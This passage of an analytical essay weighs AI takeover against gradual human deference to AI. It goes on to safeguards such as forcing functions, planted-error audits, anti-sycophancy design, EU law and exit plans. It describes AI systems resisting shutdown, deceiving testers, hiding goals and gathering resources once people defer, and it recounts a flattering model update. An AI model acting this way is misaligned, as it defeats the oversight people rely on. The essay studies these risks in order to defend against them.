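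This difference doesn't explain away the disagreement between Mowshowitz and Davidson. Suppose both gave catastrophic misalignment a 20 percent chance and ignored other early disasters. Davidson's ratio would make the disempowerment of all humans by aligned AI about 2 percent likely overall, or 2.5 percent likely if misalignment didn't cause a catastrophe first. Mowshowitz calls this outcome the default, which presumably means a figure above 50 percent. They differ mainly because Davidson expects leaders to coordinate when they see what they stand to lose, and Mowshowitz doesn't.

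### What each path requires

Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by AI acting autonomously: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The AI must pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, though it needn't be conscious or hate anyone. Compared with takeover, the deference path depends much less on the AI's abilities and goals and much more on how the people around it behave.

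| | AI takeover | Deference path |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist shutdown | Advise or decide well enough, and cheaply enough, that people stop doing it themselves |
| What AI must aim for | Something that conflicts with human interests | Nothing in particular |
| What people must fail to do | Detect the danger or contain the system | Preserve their skills and alternatives through many separate decisions |
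| How long it takes | Possibly very little time once the AI is capable enough | Decades, or a few years if people adopt AI very fast |
| What to look for | AI that deceives its testers or resists being switched off | Offices that miss planted errors, fail switch-off drills or can't take decisions back |

The deference path needs less advanced technology than a takeover, but that doesn't show it is more likely. A takeover has to succeed only once, possibly within days, while deference has to last through every election and scandal along the way, and people can change their minds at any of them.

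Suppose a country holds an election every four years, and each election has a 25 percent chance of producing a government that reverses the handover of decisions to AI. If the handover takes 20 years, there are five elections, and the chance that none of them leads to a reversal is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent. If it takes four years, there is one election, and the chance of no reversal is 75 percent. Slower adoption therefore makes a complete handover less likely, as long as the chance of reversal at each election doesn't fall.

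The chance of reversing deference to AI would probably fall from one election to the next, because people lose skills and offices build their work around the AI. If the chances of reversal at five elections were 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, deference would survive all five 44 percent of the time. The early elections would matter most, but the AI would probably be making few obvious mistakes then, and voters would have little reason to think about it. These figures are invented, and a real country might do much better or worse.

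The evidence about what each path requires is also uneven. Researchers can already observe offices that defer to AI and test whether they would manage without it. For takeover, they have laboratory cases of AI systems that tried to avoid being shut down, but nobody has seen a system defeat a country's defences. The familiarity of the early steps towards deference is a poor reason to think that path more probable, because those steps also occur in futures where people keep control.

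### How deference could make takeover easier

The two paths can also combine, because deference can make a takeover easier. An AI with hidden goals would normally have to get money, computer access or authority without being noticed. In a society that had deferred to AI for years, people would already have given it much of what it needed. The employees who might have noticed something odd would have lost the skill to do so or moved to other jobs. A government that suspected a problem might ask the same AI to investigate.

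Switching the system off would be harder too. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons an off switch might not be enough. If hospitals and power companies depended on AI as heavily as the housing office does, officials would want very strong evidence of danger before switching it off. An AI trying to gain control could exploit their hesitation without disabling any switch.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the term *capability-control gap* for the difference between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They don't think anyone can measure this gap as a single number yet. Deference could raise the risk of takeover even if AI stopped improving, because the gap also widens when people become worse at controlling the AI they have.

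Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a society comes to defer to AI on most important decisions. If it does, the chance of a takeover is 15 percent, and otherwise it is 5 percent. The total chance of takeover is then:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%

In this invented example, two-thirds of the 9 percent chance of takeover comes from futures in which people widely defer to AI. Halving the chance of widespread deference from 40 to 20 percent would lower the chance of takeover to 7 percent. Even someone who cared only about takeover would then have a reason to worry about deference.

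The paths can also make each other less likely. A failed takeover attempt would probably frighten people into checking AI much more carefully, at least for some years. A successful one would end the slower process before it was complete. However, some precautions against takeover, such as relying on AI to monitor other AI, could increase deference.

Because of these connections, ranking the two probabilities can be misleading. In "Take-Off", a future described by the Government Office for Science, people defer to an AI with hidden goals. A forecaster could count this future as a takeover or as a result of deference. If she counts it only as a takeover, she will understate the danger of deference. If she counts it as both and adds the two probabilities, she will count it twice.

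## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A safeguard only has to break one of the five links, so people can work on stopping the deference path without settling whether it is more likely than takeover. But most safeguards make people spend time on decisions that an AI could make. When the AI is the better judge, some of those decisions will be worse for the people they affect, such as patients and benefit claimants. Before choosing a safeguard, people should know about these drawbacks and decide what would show that the safeguard has stopped working.

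| Link | Safeguard | Cost when the AI is the better judge | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People follow AI unchecked | Judge first, then see the AI's answer | People cling to worse answers | First answers become blank or careless |
| 1 and 2 | AI trained against flattery and dependence | Users wait longer for help they could have had at once | Users approve more but catch fewer errors |
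| 2. Skills fade | Regular practice without AI | Some practice decisions are wrong | Unaided accuracy falls from one test to the next |
| 3. Institutions hand over decisions | Planted errors and limits on workload | Reviewers overturn good recommendations | The catch rate stays low, or staff learn to spot the planted files |
| 4. Rights weaken | A legal right to a human decision | Decisions take longer, and some are less accurate | Reviewers uphold decisions that later checks show were wrong |
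| 5. Nobody can reverse the arrangement | Exit plans and expiry dates | The institution pays for people and systems it may never need | Officials renew the system without rehearsing its removal |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The housing caseworker began to defer to the software when she started looking at its recommendation before the file. Her employer could restore the original order by having the software hide its recommendation until she enters her own decision. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

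In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI advice. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to ask for the AI's advice, and some had to wait for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

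Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, concludes from earlier research that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. But when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, none of the three forcing methods tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were also more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, so forcing functions may be least effective for the people who most need them.

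Judging first also has a drawback, because people are reluctant to give up an answer they have already reached. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people with AI advice scored about three percentage points below the AI alone. A gap of that size would mean about 300 extra mistakes in 10,000 diagnoses.

A hospital can avoid much of this loss by re-examining cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. Suppose a doctor gets 80 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, an AI gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In every 100 cases, they agree on the right answer in 72, agree on the wrong one in 2, and disagree in 26. The AI is right in 18 of those 26. If the doctor always defers to the AI, the hospital gets 90 cases right and her own diagnoses make no difference. But if a second doctor examines the 26 disputed cases and settles 22 of them correctly, the hospital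 gets 94 right. The second doctor has to settle more than 18 correctly to do better than the AI. In practice, doctors and AI tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can write down her own answer before asking. Hardly anyone will do this for a recipe, but it makes more sense for a decision about a job or an operation. She can also record the AI's predictions and check later whether they were right, since feedback combined with pay made people more selective in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. If the AI is very accurate, though, she may wait months for a mistake to learn from.

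### Practising without the AI

Airlines have faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out the next step.

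If office work is similar, a caseworker should practise by assessing a file from scratch, because correcting the AI's summary would leave out the hardest part. Suppose her office receives 1,000 claims a week and its staff decide 5 percent of them without AI. If each of those 50 files takes 20 minutes instead of two, the practice adds 15 hours of work a week, less than half of a full-time job.

Practice can also harm applicants. If the AI gets 95 percent of claims right and the staff get 85 percent right, 50 unaided decisions a week will contain about five more errors than the AI would have made, or about 260 a year. The office can correct most of these errors by comparing the caseworker's answer with the AI's before it sends the decision letter, and having a senior colleague settle any differences. The caseworker still gets practice and learns the same day where she went wrong.

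The 5 percent figure is invented, and the colonoscopy studies are little help in choosing a better one. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their procedures without AI and may still have got worse. An office therefore has to test its staff without AI a few times a year and give them more practice without it if their accuracy falls. New recruits probably need much more of this practice.

### Designing AI that doesn't build dependence

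AI developers have published principles that address dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it against their real interests. It allows reliance that a person would endorse after thinking about it. For example, someone who asks for code may just want the code, but Claude should respond differently if she has said she wants to learn. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also tells its models not to be sycophantic, and in October 2025 the company added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

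These documents state what the developers want, so they aren't evidence that the models behave that way. A developer can test for flattery by asking a model the same question twice, once as a user who favours a plan and once as a user who opposes it. If the model agrees with both, the developer can train it to give consistent answers. Dependence is harder to test for, because it takes months to develop and the developer would have to keep planting errors in the advice volunteers receive throughout.

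Users like being flattered, which makes flattery commercially difficult to prevent. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its AI on users' approval after each conversation will tend to reward flattery.

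OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began rolling the update back within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in a trial with a small number of users, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI noticed the problem because the flattery was crude enough for users to mock it in public. A model that made people slightly more dependent each month might never attract such attention.

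Developers can also limit an assistant's memory. Oberman's model suggests that frequent enough resets would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. The evidence so far is a mathematical proof, and resets would be a nuisance for users. A woman with a chronic illness would have to explain her history after each reset, and she would get worse advice whenever she forgot a detail. A reasonable compromise might be to let her keep a file of facts while the assistant forgets which arguments and tone won her approval, but developers would have to test whether this works.

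An AI that holds back answers can do harm when it knows better than its user. The mathematics tutor that gave hints was good for students preparing for an exam, but someone with chest pain needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance. Developers could make hints the default for learning and direct answers for emergencies. Most requests fall between the two, and for those the user's own choice is probably the best guide, although people who already depend on AI may choose badly.

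### Planting errors to test human review

For decades, airports have tested baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and tells the screener immediately if she misses it. A housing office can similarly test its reviewers by planting errors in claims.

Suppose an auditor prepares 50 files in which the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong and includes them among the 2,000 cases that caseworkers review in a month. If the caseworkers catch 10 of the 50, the review stops about 20 percent of errors. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percent. The auditor should use invented applicants, so that nobody loses rent support because of the test.

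The office also needs to know how often its caseworkers overturn correct recommendations. Suppose it decides 100,000 claims a year and the AI gets 2 percent of them wrong. If caseworkers catch 20 percent of these 2,000 errors, they prevent 400. If they also overturn 1 percent of the 98,000 correct recommendations, they add 980 errors, and applicants would be better off without the review. At this catch rate, review reduces errors only if caseworkers overturn fewer than about one correct recommendation in 245. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, the limit would be about one in 1,000.

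This may be a common problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that people working with an AI frequently do worse than the AI alone. A manager who sees such a result could drop the human review or try to improve it by giving each reviewer fewer files. Reading 200 files properly in a day would take about ten people. If the office can pay for only one, that reviewer could read a random tenth of the files, and the office could admit that software decides the rest.

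Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Caseworkers may likewise be more alert in a month with 50 planted errors than in an ordinary month. The auditor can reduce this effect by planting a few errors every week of the year, which should also help keep people alert. She has to model them on mistakes the AI has made, because staff will easily catch absurd errors and learn little about other kinds.

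### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has given express consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Whoever relies on an exception has to protect the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for a human to intervene.

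The word "solely" creates a loophole for an office whose caseworkers click "approve" without reading. European regulators have tried to close it with guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The ruling makes deference legally important, so an audit in which officials caught almost no planted errors could help an applicant show that the software, not the official, had decided her case.

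The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By April 2026, member states were discussing a compromise that kept the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use, because a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but that talks had to wait for the European Parliament. The existing article applies until the institutions agree on a change.

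Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply *high-risk* AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

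The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for it. The caseworker with 200 files a day may know all about the bias and still have no time to read them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the housing office, the manager, not the supplier, sets the quota. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably question whether a caseworker with two minutes per file has that support.

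These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but a July 2026 regulation (published on EUR-Lex) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although the original Act set a 2030 deadline for those meant for public authorities.

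### Whether required oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that laws like these can do harm. He compared 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms with the evidence on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies describe. Governments nevertheless use the promise of oversight to justify algorithms that would otherwise seem too flawed or controversial. For example, a council can defend its housing software by pointing out that a caseworker signs every decision, then blame the caseworker when a wrongful refusal becomes a scandal.

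Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but are more hopeful about oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that a person can oversee an AI effectively if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control, and suitable intentions. The caseworker with 200 files has the power but not the facts, so her employer could fix this by giving her more time. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or incompetent. His principles include fixed terms for overseers and decisions by more than one person.

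Defenders of human review can also reply that a reviewer can do more than catch errors. She can listen to an applicant whose situation the form doesn't cover, and she can refuse to carry out a cruel instruction. But a reviewer who never meets applicants and approves a file every two minutes does neither, so this reply supports appeals and interviews better than it supports requiring a reviewer's signature.

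Green and his critics both want oversight that works, and both need a way to measure it. Green's objection would be much weaker if a law required an agency to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught, before launch and every year afterward. An agency that failed the test would have to improve its review or openly automate the decision. If it automated the decision, the law should give applicants a strong right of appeal and put the burden of proof on the agency, because nobody would have checked their cases in advance.

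### Keeping a way out

An *exit plan* sets out how an institution would work if it had to stop using an AI system. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have one for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A housing office's plan would cover who can assess claims by hand, how to export the data in a form other software can read, and which claims to decide first. Staff wouldn't have to match the AI's speed. If 150 of the 1,000 weekly claims come from people facing eviction, staff who can decide 600 a week can handle all of those and 450 others.

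An unrehearsed plan is poor evidence that an office could manage without its AI system, so the institutional checklist includes a month of working without it. The main cost is the salaries of people the office doesn't need on an ordinary day. When the AI is more accurate than the staff, decisions will also be less accurate during that month, though the AI could still check the urgent cases.

With an *expiry date*, officials lose the authority to use the AI unless an elected body votes to renew it, so the arrangement is reconsidered even without a scandal. But experience with surveillance law is discouraging. Section 702, which the US Congress passed in 2008 with an expiry date, allows surveillance of foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite repeated findings that officials had misused it.

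Expiry would also achieve little if refusing to renew meant closing the office, since no councillor would vote for that. The council could instead decide in advance that, without a renewal, the AI will stop deciding claims in one district and only advise there. Councillors would then be voting on a change that the office could survive. If the AI decides claims better than people do, applicants in that district would be worse off, which is a reason to start with a small district and compare its results with those of the others.

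### Measuring and protecting human influence

A government could not use any of these measures to judge whether people were losing influence over society as a whole. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. In culture, they would measure how much of the most widely consumed content humans create, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. They would also track AI's role in courts, policy and security, and how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

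Most of these figures would be hard to interpret on their own. Tax law was too complex for most citizens long before AI, and a singer who uses AI to clean up a recording hasn't lost her influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A statistical office could provide more direct evidence by publishing how many public services had passed a switch-off drill and what share of planted errors their staff caught.

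"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes several ways to protect human influence, including requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing the revenue AI generates, with some of the proceeds used to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The paper expects limits of this kind to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because they reduce the value AI can produce, and the greater the reduction, the more companies gain by evading them. Countries that adopted the limits might also fall behind those that didn't, leaving the most powerful economies where people had the least influence.

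Kulveit and colleagues place more hope in measures that make people better at steering society, such as faster and more representative democratic processes, tools for forecasting a policy's results, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. A delegate could help a tenant who has no time to follow housing policy. But if she can't tell whether it represents her well, she is deferring again. She would need some way to check it, such as an independent group that tests how well delegates represent known preferences. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

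They think success will depend on international coordination, and a recent British proposal is a modest step towards it. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants countries to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

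Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which has more to do with takeover than with deference. The guardrail on people's ability to step in matters for both, but a working off switch might satisfy it even in a country whose offices couldn't open without AI. Negotiators could cover this case by adding switch-off drills for essential public services. The compact is still only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.
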